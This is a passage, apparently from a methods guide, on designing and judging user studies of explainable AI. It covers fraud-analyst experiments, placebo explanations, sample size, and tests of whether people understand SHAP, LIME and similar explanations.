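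| Information shown | Planned cases | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Legitimate sales blocked | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction data only | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 |
| Data and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 |
| Data, score and LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 |
| Data, score and SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 |

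The analysts were most accurate, and slowest, without the model's help. When they saw the model's score, their accuracy fell to about that of a coin toss, and adding explanations raised it by 5.5 to 8.7 points. The paper's abstract says that all the explainers improved accuracy over the score alone, but its results section adds that the improvement was not statistically significant. The second study's paper mistakenly describes this improvement as significant.

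The explanations may have been useful despite the lack of significance. Jesus and colleagues planned the third stage to detect differences of 15 points, and a test of that size could easily miss a true gain of 7. Even the harm from showing the score is uncertain, because its p-value of 0.08 passes the 10% threshold that the researchers used but not the more common 5%.

The share of fraud also varied between the stages, although the researchers aimed for 50% in each. The published percentages fit 92 frauds among 200 judgments in the first stage and 104 among 196 in the second. The analysts approved most payments, so a higher share of fraud lowered their accuracy. If exactly half the cases in both stages had been fraud, the same error rates on fraudulent and on legitimate payments would give accuracies of 60.1% and 52.7%. The drop after seeing the score would then be 7 points instead of 11,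 and the gains from the explanations would be about 4 to 7 points.

### The second fraud study

In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment under conditions closer to the analysts' normal work.

| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Share of fraud | 50% | 15%, the real rate |
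| Analysts' choices | Approve or decline | Approve, decline or escalate |
| Main measures | Accuracy and time | Money lost and time |
| Conditions | Data only, score, three explainers | The same five and two placebo explanations |
| Cases per condition | 200 or 300 | 500 |

They found no evidence that any of the explainers helped and concluded that seemingly trivial design choices can lead to misleading results. Readers can use the first study's figures to check how much some of these choices matter.

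### Choosing the cases and the score

When half the payments are fraud, an analyst who approves everything is right 50% of the time. At the real rate of 15%, the same analyst is right 85% of the time and has caught nothing. Accuracy treats every error as equal, but a retailer does not. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore used percent dollar regret, the share of the possible revenue that the analysts' decisions lost:

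Percent dollar regret = 100 × (0.8 × value of legitimate sales blocked + 3 × value of frauds approved) / (4 × value of all legitimate sales)

With these parameters, blocking a legitimate sale costs 0.8 times its value, and approving a fraud costs 3 times its value. The 4 sets the possible revenue from a legitimate sale at four times its value. Changing only the 4 would multiply every condition's regret by the same factor, so it cannot affect which condition does best.

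Take 20 sales of $100 each, of which 17 are legitimate and 3 are frauds. The possible revenue is 4 × $1,700 = $6,800.

| Analyst's mistakes | Accuracy | Loss | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks 4 legitimate sales | 80% | 0.8 × $400 = $320 | 4.7% |
| Approves all 3 frauds | 85% | 3 × $300 = $900 | 13.2% |

The second analyst is more accurate but loses nearly three times as much money. The losses depend on the parameters. If a missed fraud cost only its own value, the second analyst would lose $300, or 4.4%, and come out slightly ahead. The people who bear the costs should therefore set the parameters before anyone sees the results. The researchers should then check whether other reasonable values change the conclusion, as Amarasinghe and colleagues did.

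The table below gives a rough version of the same measure for the first study. It is based on the study's published rates of frauds caught and sales blocked, and on the assumptions that 15% of the payments are fraud and that all payments have the same value.

| Information shown | Accuracy at 15% fraud | Regret at 15% fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction data only | 77.0% | 11.6% |
| Data and score | 72.1% | 13.8% |
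| Data, score and LIME | 80.5% | 11.7% |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 78.1% | 12.4% |
| Data, score and SHAP | 79.5% | 11.5% |
| Approving every payment | 85.0% | 13.2% |

The data-only condition had the highest accuracy in the original experiment. Here all three explainers beat it, because they led analysts to block fewer legitimate sales, which now make up most of the cases. Data only, LIME and SHAP have almost the same regret. Analysts who saw only the score do worse than someone who approves everything.

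Analysts still did better on both measures with the explainers than with the score alone. So the fraud rate and the scoring rule cannot explain why the gain disappeared in the second study unless the analysts also behaved differently when fraud was rarer. They may well have, since people who expect less fraud tend to flag fewer payments. But the gain in the first study was not statistically significant, so it may have been chance.

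Changing the fraud rate can also make the model's score misleading. Suppose that in ordinary review work, 15% of the payments with a score of 0.15 are fraud. If researchers raise the overall share of fraud from 15% to 50%, half of the payments with that score will be fraud, and an analyst who reads the score as a 15% chance of fraud will approve too many of them. In the first study, analysts caught fewer frauds after seeing the score, as this would predict, but they also blocked more legitimate sales, which the higher fraud rate doesn't explain.

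A realistic fraud rate makes estimates of how many frauds analysts catch less precise, because 500 payments at 15% fraud contain only 75 frauds, against 250 in a balanced sample. If a condition is very rare, a realistic sample might contain no cases of it. Researchers may then have to add cases, tell the experts roughly how common the condition is in the sample, and reweight the results to the real rate. Reweighting adjusts for the different mix of cases, but it can't show how the experts would have behaved at the real rate.

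The number of model errors also matters, because explanations should help most when the model is wrong. In *Explainability in Focus*, the report of a 2025 research seminar, Stumpf, Teso and Daly advise including about 3 errors in a set of 20 medical images, since too many could quickly destroy the experts' trust. This is sensible for maintaining trust, but ten experts would then provide only 30 judgments of wrong predictions, so a study of how experts handle errors needs more experts or more cases.

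The choices on screen should also match those in the expert's job. If the only options are approve and decline, an analyst who would normally escalate a doubtful payment has to guess, and an explanation that would have led the analyst to escalate the right cases gets no credit. If the study allows escalation, the researchers need to set a scoring penalty for it in advance, because without one the analyst who escalates most often would appear to perform best.

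### Who counts as an expert

Experts should be used to making the decision being studied from the kind of information the study gives them, and a job title can be too broad a criterion for choosing them. A money-laundering investigator and a payment analyst both deal with financial crime, but the investigator may spend days on one case, while the analysts in the first study took about a minute. Familiarity with the software also matters. Those analysts were experienced users of the fraud system, so they did not have to learn the screen during the experiment, but they may already have had opinions about the model. A newly hired analyst could react differently to the same explanation.

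The choice of experts also depends on the purpose of the explanation. Stumpf and colleagues distinguish the developers who improve a model before release, the domain experts who may advise them, the users who later work with it, and auditors. A radiologist is the right participant for a study of diagnosis, but might not be for a study of whether an explanation helps developers find faulty training data.

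A study with real experts can still be unrealistic. In *Knowledge-Integrated Representation Learning for Crypto Anomaly Detection under Extreme Label Scarcity* (2026), 24 anti-money-laundering professionals reviewed flagged cryptocurrency activity with two kinds of explanation, a list of features and a path of linked transactions. They rated the path explanations higher, and the paper concludes that the results "confirm" the system is ready for audit work. But these ratings measure plausibility and perceived usability, not whether the investigators would have closed the right cases. The paper also describes all the differences as significant at the 0.001 level, but its table gives weaker thresholds of 0.004 and 0.012 for two of the ratings. The fraud studies had only three experts, but those experts made real decisions that the researchers could check.

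Experts are scarce, so it makes sense to test the instructions and software on lay participants first. They can find problems such as a confusing button or a broken timer.

### Comparing explanations with the right control

In the first fraud study, the apparent effect of SHAP depends on the comparison. SHAP appears to lower accuracy by 2 points compared with the transaction data alone, but to raise it by 9 points compared with the score without an explanation. The first comparison measures the combined effect of the score and the explanation. Only the second isolates what the explanation adds, so the main control for an explanation should be the same prediction without it.

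Haag (2026) pooled 33 studies in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* and also found that the benefit depended on the control. People given a prediction and an explanation did better than people with no support by 0.52, but better than people given only the prediction by 0.09. These figures are standardized mean differences, which divide the difference between two groups' averages by how much individuals vary. If individuals' accuracy typically varies by 10 points around the average, the effects are about 5 points and 1 point. A researcher who compared an explained prediction with no support could credit the explanation with a gain that came mostly from the prediction.

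A no-support condition is still worth keeping when experts can do the task alone. Without it, Jesus and colleagues would have reported that explanations improved accuracy but missed that the analysts may have been better off without the model.

A before-and-after comparison is weaker than either control. If a model improves after experts use explanations to correct it, their corrections might have been just as good without the explanations. Stumpf and colleagues therefore recommend having a second group of experts correct the model without seeing explanations.

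The prediction-only control can't show whether an explanation helps because of its content. A list of colored bars may affect an analyst whatever it contains, for example by slowing the decision down or making the score look well founded. A placebo explanation, which has the same format as the real one but random or irrelevant content, tests for this. If experts do equally well with the real explanation and the placebo, and better with both than with the prediction alone, the benefit came from being shown an explanation, regardless of its content.

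| Comparison | What a difference would show |
|---|---|
| Score against data only | The effect of the prediction |
| Explanation against score | The total effect of adding the explanation |
| Placebo against score | The effect of adding something that looks like an explanation |
| Explanation against placebo | The effect of the explanation's content |

Different placebos can lead to different conclusions. A random attribution might point analysts to the wrong features and make their decisions worse, so a mediocre explanation could beat it without being useful. An empty explanation, such as a sentence that rephrases the prediction, is less likely to mislead, but experts may notice that it adds no information and stop reading. Amarasinghe and colleagues used two placebo conditions as well as the score alone, which guards against both problems. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) uses a smaller version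 of this design, with one group each for no explanation, a placebo and an explanation people can act on. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) argues that "no explanation" is too easy a baseline for new methods.

The conditions should otherwise be as similar as possible, with the same prediction, layout and time limit. If the study compares interfaces, they should also give access to the same information. The crypto study had no prediction-only condition and no placebo, so it can show which of its two formats the professionals preferred, but not whether either was better than the alert alone.

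### Assigning cases and ordering the conditions

Researchers with hundreds of participants can randomly assign each person to one condition. This doesn't work with three analysts, because the difference between two conditions would also be the difference between two people. Each analyst therefore has to work in every condition. Analysts can't judge the same payment twice, since they might remember it, so researchers randomly assign payments to conditions instead, as Amarasinghe and colleagues did with their explanations. Balancing the conditions by fraud and by value also helps, because a few very large sales could otherwise determine the regret.

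Randomly assigning cases doesn't remove the effects of stage order. Jesus and colleagues ran their stages in a fixed sequence so that analysts could get used to each new kind of information. Decisions took 15 seconds less in the second stage than in the first, which may be due to the score or to practice. The second study had a similar weakness, which its authors acknowledge. The analysts worked with TreeSHAP, the version of SHAP for tree models, at the start and with the placebos at the end. If they became faster over time, TreeSHAP would look slower than it is and the placebos faster. If they became tired or bored, the placebos would look less accurate than they are.

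In *ContextBuddy* (2025), people investigated network security alerts first alone, then with an AI assistant that gave guidance once, and finally with a version they could consult repeatedly. Their accuracy was 65.4%, 86.5% and 65.4%, respectively. The researchers had expected the last version to do well, and suggest that its position at the end affected performance. We can't tell from these figures whether accuracy fell because repeated consultation is unhelpful or because people were tired.

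The same study shows the danger of using few cases. The percentages fit 13 people each making four judgments per condition, or 52 in total for each condition. The assistant's one-time guidance produced 11 more correct answers than working alone, and 7 of those were for false alarms, which nobody identified correctly in the other two conditions. If everyone in a condition saw the same false alarm, most of the assistant's apparent benefit could have come from one easier alert.

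Rotating the conditions solves much of this. The following plan has three analysts, three conditions and three sets of cases (A, B and C).

| | First session | Second session | Third session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst 1 | Score, set A | Explanation, set B | Placebo, set C |
| Analyst 2 | Explanation, set C | Placebo, set A | Score, set B |
| Analyst 3 | Placebo, set B | Score, set C | Explanation, set A |

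Each condition appears once in every session, once with every analyst and once with every set of cases. Practice, individual skill and an unusually hard set therefore affect all three conditions about equally.

The plan does not remove carryover, which happens when one condition changes how people behave in the next. An analyst who has spent a morning with SHAP may have learned that new email addresses strongly affect the model's score, and will still know this when only the score is on screen. The explanation then looks less useful than it was, because it also helped the analyst in the control condition. The placebo condition follows the explanation for two of the three analysts and never follows the score. Adding three analysts with the reverse order would balance this, but analysts would still remember what they had learned. For this reason, Haag excluded studies in which the same people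 worked in several conditions. With few experts, it is usually most practical to accept some carryover, report the first session's results separately, and check whether they agree with the overall results.

### How many experts, and how many cases

Suppose a hospital compares two interfaces by giving each to a different group of 10 radiologists, who judge 65 scans each. Each group provides 650 judgments, but these are worth far fewer than 650 independent ones. A careful radiologist tends to be right on many scans and a hurried one wrong on many, so the judgments of one person resemble each other. The within-expert correlation measures this resemblance, from 0 for none to 1 if an expert's judgments are all equally right or wrong. The number of independent judgments they are worth is:

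Effective sample size = total judgments / (1 + (judgments per expert − 1) × correlation)

With a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size is 650 / (1 + 64 × 0.1) = 650 / 7.4, or about 88. Treating all 650 as independent will make the results look far more certain than they are.

Adding cases doesn't help much. The table keeps the correlation at 0.1.

| Experts per group | Cases per expert | Total judgments | Effective sample size |
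|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65 | 650 | 88 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 99 |
| 20 | 33 | 660 | 157 |
| 40 | 65 | 2,600 | 351 |

Ten experts can never provide the equivalent of more than 100 independent judgments, however many cases they judge. Twenty experts with half the cases each provide nearly twice as many as ten, for about the same total work. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 60% to 70% accuracy at the usual 5% threshold, a study needs roughly 350 independent judgments in each group. The last row is close to that, but it requires about 80 radiologists in total, which few hospitals could provide.

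This is the main reason to have every expert work in every condition. A careful analyst is then careful both with and without the explanation, so differences in skill cancel out. The number of experts still limits how far the result applies to other experts. Suppose SHAP changes the accuracy of three analysts by +12, +6 and −3 points. The average is +5, but with only three analysts the 95% confidence interval runs from about −14 to +24. Both fraud studies therefore provide some evidence about their own three analysts but only weak evidence about fraud analysts in general, however many payments each analyst reviewed.

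A mixed model, a regression that allows for differences between experts and between cases, is the usual way to analyze such data. For correct and incorrect decisions it can take this form:

log-odds of a correct decision = b₀ + b₁ × explanation + expert effect + case effect

Here "explanation" is 1 if the expert saw one and 0 if not. The expert effect is higher for more skilled people, the case effect is higher for easier cases, and b₁ is the effect the researchers want to estimate. If b₁ is 0.4, the explanation multiplies the odds of a correct decision by about 1.5, which would raise an expert's accuracy from 60% to 69%. A fuller version lets b₁ vary between experts, since an explanation may help some and hinder others, and leaving out this variation makes the result look more certain than it is.

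Three analysts are too few to estimate how much analysts in general vary. Amarasinghe and colleagues instead controlled for each analyst in their regressions, which removes differences in skill but limits the conclusion to the people in the study. With 500 cases per condition, the study could also have missed a modest benefit. If analysts are right about 80% of the time, a comparison of two conditions has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 7 percentage points. A gain of 2 or 3 points would probably go undetected, though it could be worth a lot of money to a large retailer. The result is reasonable evidence against a large improvement in that setting, but weak evidence against a small one.

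### How published studies compare

Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies*, reviewed 607 explainable AI papers that included a user study. Most of the studies had no baseline or no placebo explanations, were hard to reproduce, and did not discuss their limitations. Their participants and tasks also tended to be unlike the real users and their work. The researchers want the field to rely less on computed tests and give more recognition to good user studies. Relying less on computed tests needs some care, because user studies cannot replace tests of faithfulness.

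When selecting studies for the meta-analysis, Haag excluded 82 articles that reported people's performance with a relevant type of explanation but lacked a suitable control group, which left 27.

*Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023) covers 220 papers with user studies published between 2012 and July 2022, and reports that most gave no reason for the number of people they recruited. Jesus and colleagues justified their sample size by using the first two stages of their study to calculate how many cases the third would need, and stated the difference they wanted to detect. Readers can therefore see that the study was too small to reliably detect gains of the size it found, which they couldn't have judged from the number of cases alone.

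The economist and behavioral scientist Collins (2025) describes similar problems in *Why I don’t trust most human-AI interaction experimental research*, after reading hundreds of experiments on how people work with AI. Many were too small, few were preregistered, and fewer than 10% of the papers had openly available data. These are Collins's impressions, not a systematic count. Preregistration would still address a problem in the fraud studies, because a researcher who can choose between accuracy, regret and speed after seeing the results can usually find one that favors the explanation.

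The pooled results suggest that weak methods inflate the apparent benefit of explanations. Haag compared predictions shown with explanations to predictions alone and found an average effect of 0.05 in studies with a low risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in those with a high risk. The effect in the low-risk studies was too small to distinguish from zero.

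## Testing whether people understand the explanation and the model

A study that records only clinicians' decisions cannot show why an explanation failed to improve them. The clinicians may have misread the explanation, or read it correctly but still been unable to predict what the model would do with the next patient. Comprehension tests can separate these failures if they include questions about both the explanation and the model. Studies often include only one kind of question, or combine the answers to both into a single score.

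### Questions about the chart and questions about the model

The earlier hospital model, risk = 0.1 + 0.5a + 0.3b + 0c, gives 0.9 for a patient with all three findings. If each finding occurs in half of all patients, independently of the others, the model's average output is 0.5, and a SHAP chart for this patient shows +0.25 for a, +0.15 for b and 0 for c.

If a clinician is asked what the risk would be if the patient did not have a, the model's answer is 0.4, but a clinician who subtracts the bar for a from the output gets 0.65. The bar compares this patient with the average patient, who has a 50% chance of having a, so it shows only half the effect of removing the finding. Even a more careful clinician could not work out the answer from the chart, because a different model, risk = 0.3 + 0.2a + 0.4ab, produces exactly the same three bars but would give this patient a risk of 0.3 without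 a. The correct answer is therefore 0.4 if the question is about the model and "cannot tell" if it is about the chart.

| What the question tests | Sample question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the explanation | Which finding raised this patient's risk most, compared with the average patient? | a |
| Knowing its limits | From this chart alone, what would the risk be without a? | Cannot tell |
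| Knowing its limits | From this chart alone, is a the most important finding for every patient? | Cannot tell |
| Forward simulation | A new patient has b and c but not a. Will the model call the risk high (above 0.5)? | No, it gives 0.4 |
| Predicting the effect of a changed input | If the original patient did not have b, would the model still call the risk high? | Yes, it gives 0.6 |
| Predicting the model's errors | In which patients is the model most likely to miss a high risk? | Those whose main warning sign is c |

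The last answer assumes that c really is a warning sign, which the evaluator has to confirm from recorded outcomes. It is easier to show clinicians individual patient cases and ask whether the model classified each one correctly. Half of the predictions should be wrong, because otherwise a clinician could score well by always answering "correctly". These questions test medical knowledge as well as knowledge of the model, and they are the closest to a clinician's actual task of deciding whether to accept a prediction.

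Clinicians who fail the questions about reading the chart need a clearer chart or better training. If clinicians pass those questions but fail the ones about the model, the explanation may be unfaithful, or faithful but missing information they need.

### Scoring forward simulation

People can often predict a model's outputs without any explanation, so the useful score is how much explanations improve their accuracy. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The students predicted the outputs of two neural networks. One classified movie reviews as positive or negative, and the other used census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Before seeing any explanations, the students correctly predicted about 63% of the outputs for reviews and 71% for incomes, where guessing would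 give 50%.

An explanation can also reveal the output that people are asked to predict. LIME's display includes the model's predicted probability, so a person tested on the same case can copy it. The hospital's SHAP chart has the same problem, because adding the bars to the average gives the model's output, 0.9. Hase and Bansal found three earlier studies that tested people on the same cases that had been explained to them. In their own forward simulation test, they explained one set of cases and tested the students on another.

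People who know the subject can also score well without understanding the model. The income model was right 83% of the time, so anyone who knew the true answers could have predicted 83% of its outputs. This is especially a problem with domain experts, since a cardiologist might predict the model's output just by diagnosing the patient. Hase and Bansal used equal numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives, so someone who answered with the truth would have matched the model only half the time.

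For forward simulation, the students studied 16 cases with the true answers and the model's outputs, then predicted the outputs for up to 32 new cases. They then reviewed the same 16 cases with explanations added and predicted the new cases again. For counterfactual simulation, they saw a case, the model's output for that case, and an altered version, then predicted the output for the altered version. In the second round, they also saw an explanation of the original case. The model's output stayed the same for half of the altered versions.

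The study compared five kinds of explanation. Two were LIME and prototypes. The third, Anchor, gives a rule under which the prediction will very probably stay the same. The fourth, a "decision boundary" method, shows a series of small edits that lead to a different prediction. The fifth combined the other four. The table gives the gains in percentage points. Its left two columns and right two columns divide the same answers in different ways.

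| Explanation | Reviews | Incomes | Forward simulation | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.0 | **11.3** | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| Anchor | 1.7 | 5.0 | 0.9 | 5.7 |
| Prototype | 3.7 | 1.7 | −2.6 | **9.5** |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | 5.3 | −0.9 | 2.5 |
| Combination | 3.8 | 0.3 | −2.1 | 7.4 |

Only the two gains in bold were statistically significant. Even these are tentative, because 20 comparisons at the 5% threshold would produce about one such result by chance. The confidence intervals extend 8 to 13 points either side of each estimate, so the study could easily have missed real gains from the other methods.

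One test item shows that an explanation can be accurate but unhelpful. The model had rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and Anchor gave "bittersweet" as the condition for that prediction. The altered review replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed two other words. Anchor's rule applies only when "bittersweet" is present, so it gave the students no information about the new sentence. Across all the explanation methods, 7 of 13 answers to this item were right.

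Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement between rounds to the explanations, but the students had also had a second look at the examples and more practice. The changes close to zero for several methods suggest that practice alone did not help much. A control group that goes through both rounds without explanations would settle the matter:

Gain from the explanation = (second round − first round, with explanation) − (second round − first round, without)

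If clinicians improve from 55% to 70% with explanations and a control group improves from 55% to 60% without them, the explanations account for 10 of the 15 points.

Some researchers now have language models make the predictions, since recruiting people is slow and expensive. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) used both human users and language model judges in a before-and-after design like the one above. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models can bypass the explanation. A language model that works out the answer from the input alone will score the same whatever the explanation contains. It could still help find and remove questions that people can answer without an explanation, but its score is not evidence of what a clinician understands.

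### Whether prediction tests carry over to real decisions

An explanation that helps clinicians predict a model's output may not help them with their actual work. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested both uses of explanations with photographs of meals. In one experiment, 183 people predicted whether a simulated AI would decide that fat made up at least a given share of the nutrients on the plate. In another, 102 people made that decision themselves, 65 of them with the AI's recommendation and an explanation. The explanations were either four similar plates or a list of the ingredients the AI had recognized. The AI was right 75% of the time.

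| | Similar plates | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI: accuracy | 64% | 64% |
| Predicting the AI: share who preferred this explanation | 62% | 38% |
| Deciding about the meal: accuracy when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Deciding about the meal: accuracy when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Deciding about the meal: share who preferred this explanation | 37% | 63% |

Accuracy in the prediction task did not indicate that people would catch more of the AI's errors when the explanation showed similar plates. People's preferences also reversed between the tasks, and those making the real decision preferred the explanation that helped them catch fewer errors.

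Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the prediction task forces people to study the explanation, whereas people making a decision can skip it and accept the recommendation. In a small follow-up consistent with this, 11 people did the real task while thinking aloud, which also demands attention. Eight of them preferred the similar plates, as most people had in the prediction task.

The experiment shows that a prediction test can miss a difference that matters, but not how often this happens. It compared only one pair of explanations, and the participants were lay people. The disagreement was also limited to cases where the AI was wrong, and overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two explanations in either task.

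Prediction tests are still useful for ruling explanations out. If clinicians cannot predict the model's behavior when the task makes them study the explanation, they are unlikely to do so on a busy ward. A good score shows that they can learn about the model from the explanation, but not that they will at work. For an auditor or an engineer deciding whether to release a model, anticipating its behavior is part of the job, so the test is much closer to the real task.

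### Questions the explanation cannot answer

In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) studied what people do when an explanation doesn't contain what they want to know. They interviewed nine people who had applied for a credit card but had no formal training in machine learning. A neural network had given a fictional applicant, Alex, a score of 31 for a higher credit limit. Participants saw three explanations of the score, one at a time: a SHAP chart, a counterfactual, and an individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot, which shows how the prediction for one person changes as one feature varies and the rest stay fixed.

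For each explanation, the researchers asked participants which three features had affected the score most, whether a feature's current value had helped or hurt, whether increasing it would raise the score, and what Alex could change to reach 50. No single explanation contained enough information to answer all four questions. Participants generally answered correctly when the explanation included the information they needed, but when it didn't, they rarely noticed and instead made up a rule for getting an answer from it.

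| Explanation | What participants wanted to know | What they assumed | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP chart | What increasing a feature would do | The size and sign of its contribution show the effect of changing it | 4 of 9 |
| Counterfactual | Which features mattered most | The features in the smallest successful change mattered most | 7 of 9 |
| Counterfactual | Whether a current value helped or hurt | The direction of the required change shows this | 4 of 9 |
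| ICE plot | Which features mattered most | The size or shape of the curve shows importance | 9 of 9 |
| ICE plot | Whether a pattern holds for other applicants | Alex's curves apply to everyone | 9 of 9 |

These assumptions are reasonable guesses, and some would give the right answer in a simple model. In the hospital model, the finding with the longest bar is also the one whose removal lowers the risk most. But whether a guess works depends on details of the model and the explanation method that the screen does not show. Xuan and colleagues call explanations "leaky" when people need such details to interpret them correctly.

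To provide the missing information, the researchers first put all three explanations on one dashboard. Together, the explanations contained enough information to answer every question, but participants tended to settle on the one they found most intuitive and use it for everything. One participant had ranked the features by their ICE curves, saw that the SHAP chart seemed to match, and took this as proof that ICE curves show importance. Another could not make sense of the SHAP chart and relied on the ICE plot alone.

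A chat system that answered each question with a suitable explanation did not reliably correct the mistakes either. One participant read about feature importance and still believed that features in a counterfactual must be the important ones. Neither interface explained why the original inference was wrong, so participants could accept the new information without giving up the old assumption.

Xuan and colleagues then built a chat system that checks whether the explanation on screen can answer the user's question. If it cannot, the system explains why and shows another explanation that can. They tested it online with 316 people, most of whom reported little familiarity with AI. Each person saw either SHAP charts or ICE plots, in one of three conditions. The baseline group received the explanation with a short note on what it shows. A second group could also use a limited chat system that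 explained why the explanation could not answer a question but did not offer another one. The third group used the full system. People in the chat groups had to ask at least five questions about each of two sample applicants.

Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants without using the chat system. The explanation contained enough information to answer four of them. For the other six, the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation".

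| Condition | SHAP: answerable questions | SHAP: unanswerable questions | ICE: unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 67.6% | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Limits explained | 79.2% | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Limits explained, plus a second explanation | 80.4% | 65.7% | 60.6% |

Explaining the limits raised accuracy on the unanswerable questions by 21 points for SHAP and 18 for ICE, and adding a suitable second explanation raised it by a further 16 and 26 points, respectively. All four differences were statistically significant. Even with the full system, people gave an unsupported answer to more than a third of these questions.

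Someone who always chose "cannot tell" would score 60% on this test without understanding anything, so answerable and unanswerable questions need separate scores. The chat groups' accuracy on the answerable SHAP questions also rose, and the full system improved answers to the answerable ICE questions by 13 points, so these groups had not simply learned to choose "cannot tell". However, they spent about six minutes longer on the study than the baseline group. The system's knowledge of common mistakes came from the interviews, which covered much the same things as the final test. Its users may therefore have learned the specific limits that the test covered rather than a general habit of asking what an explanation leaves out.

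No group in the experiment received extra explanations without being told about the limits, so the finding that extra explanations fail to repair misunderstandings rests on the nine interviews. The experiment shows that extra explanations help when the system also explains what was wrong. Both studies used lay participants, so clinicians or loan officers might make different assumptions. To test for these assumptions, an evaluator only needs to add a few unanswerable questions and a "cannot tell" option to an existing questionnaire.

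### What machine learning professionals misread

Technical training does not remove the problem. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists at a large technology company as they examined an income model. Some used SHAP, and others used a generalized additive model, which people can read directly because it adds up a separate curve for each input. The researchers had built six common problems into the exercise, such as changing the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, which produced a spike in the model's predictions at that age. One participant wrote of the spike, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Four of the 11 noticed this problem, and on average each person found 2.5 of the six. Their average confidence that they understood the charts was 5.6 out of 7.

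In a survey of 197 people with machine learning experience, only 5.6% could accurately describe what the scores in an explanation of a single prediction represented, and 54.6% did not understand them at all. This is a demanding test, since a person can identify the top feature without being able to define the scale. On multiple-choice questions about the charts, people who felt more confident in their understanding tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.49). But when the researchers rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared at the top, people found the explanations about as reasonable as the real ones, though they were less confident in the model.

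In a later experiment, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, asked 119 machine learning practitioners five multiple-choice questions about a similar model. The questions included which feature to remove, what the model had predicted for one person, and which change would alter another prediction. A control group worked with ordinary code and data, and the other four groups each had an interpretability tool. The control group answered 59% of the questions correctly, compared with 41% to 44% for the groups with tools. Two of the five options for each question counted as correct, so the groups with tools did little better than the 40% expected from guessing.

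The control group also spent about 20 minutes on the questions, while the groups using the tools spent 3 to 5. Kaur and colleagues conclude that the tools encouraged people to settle for an answer that seemed good enough. The study's design may exaggerate the harm, because each question included a wrong option that looked right on the charts, and the control group did not see those charts by default. Still, charts can make wrong answers look right in real work too. The two interactive tools did no better than the static ones.

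These participants knew machine learning but were not specialists in the subject of the predictions, whereas the reverse is usually true of clinicians. Medical knowledge could help clinicians spot an implausible explanation, but it could also lead them to think of a convincing medical reason for a prediction the model made on other grounds. Results from data scientists therefore cannot replace a comprehension test with clinicians.

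### Feeling that one understands

Asking people whether they understand is quicker than testing them, but people tend to overestimate how well they can explain complex things such as locks or the tides, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) looked for this illusion in people using SHAP explanations. Participants explored a table of 16 loan requests in which colors showed how each detail affected the predicted risk of default. They then described in writing how the model worked, answered eight questions about its predictions, and saw their results. After each stage, they rated their understanding from 1 to 7.

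| Stage | 40 people with a moderator | 107 people online |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions without explanations | – | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After describing the model | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After the eight questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The explanations made the online group feel they understood the model better, but participants in that group answered only 2.7 of the eight questions correctly on average, and those in the moderated group answered 2.9. Guessing would have given 1.9. In the original psychology experiments, people lowered their ratings of their own understanding when they tried to explain how something worked. Here that happened only in the moderated group. The online group's ratings barely changed until participants saw their results, and then fell below their starting level.

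A middling rating of one's own understanding may not conflict with a low score. Chromik and colleagues defined level 4 as understanding the relative importance of the features, whereas most of the questions asked for the predicted risk to within a range of about 20 percentage points. Stronger evidence that people overestimated their understanding is that they lowered their ratings after seeing their results, which suggests they had expected to do better.

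Hase and Bansal also found no evidence that higher ratings of explanations went with more accurate predictions in the counterfactual test. Students had rated how well each explanation showed why the model "thought what it did". The combined explanations were among the highest rated but did not clearly improve accuracy.

More careful questionnaires do not entirely solve this. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, developed a six-item scale for how predictable a system feels and used it in a study of 200 people with a text sentiment classifier. Scores on the scale helped predict how accurately people anticipated the model's outputs. But adding explanations changed how predictable the model felt without changing people's accuracy. Making the model more random lowered their accuracy, yet it did not feel less predictable. An evaluator who used only the questionnaire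 would have misjudged both changes. Asking for a confidence rating with each test answer, as Chromik and colleagues did, is more informative because it shows which wrong answers people are sure about.

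## Assessing usability and learning from experts' comments

A clinician who understands an explanation in a test may still ignore it at work because it takes too long to find or leaves out the normal range for a lab value. Researchers look for such problems by giving people questionnaires, which produce a score within minutes, and by watching and interviewing them, which takes hours but shows what to change.

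### What the common questionnaires measure

| Questionnaire | What people rate | Range | What the score leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
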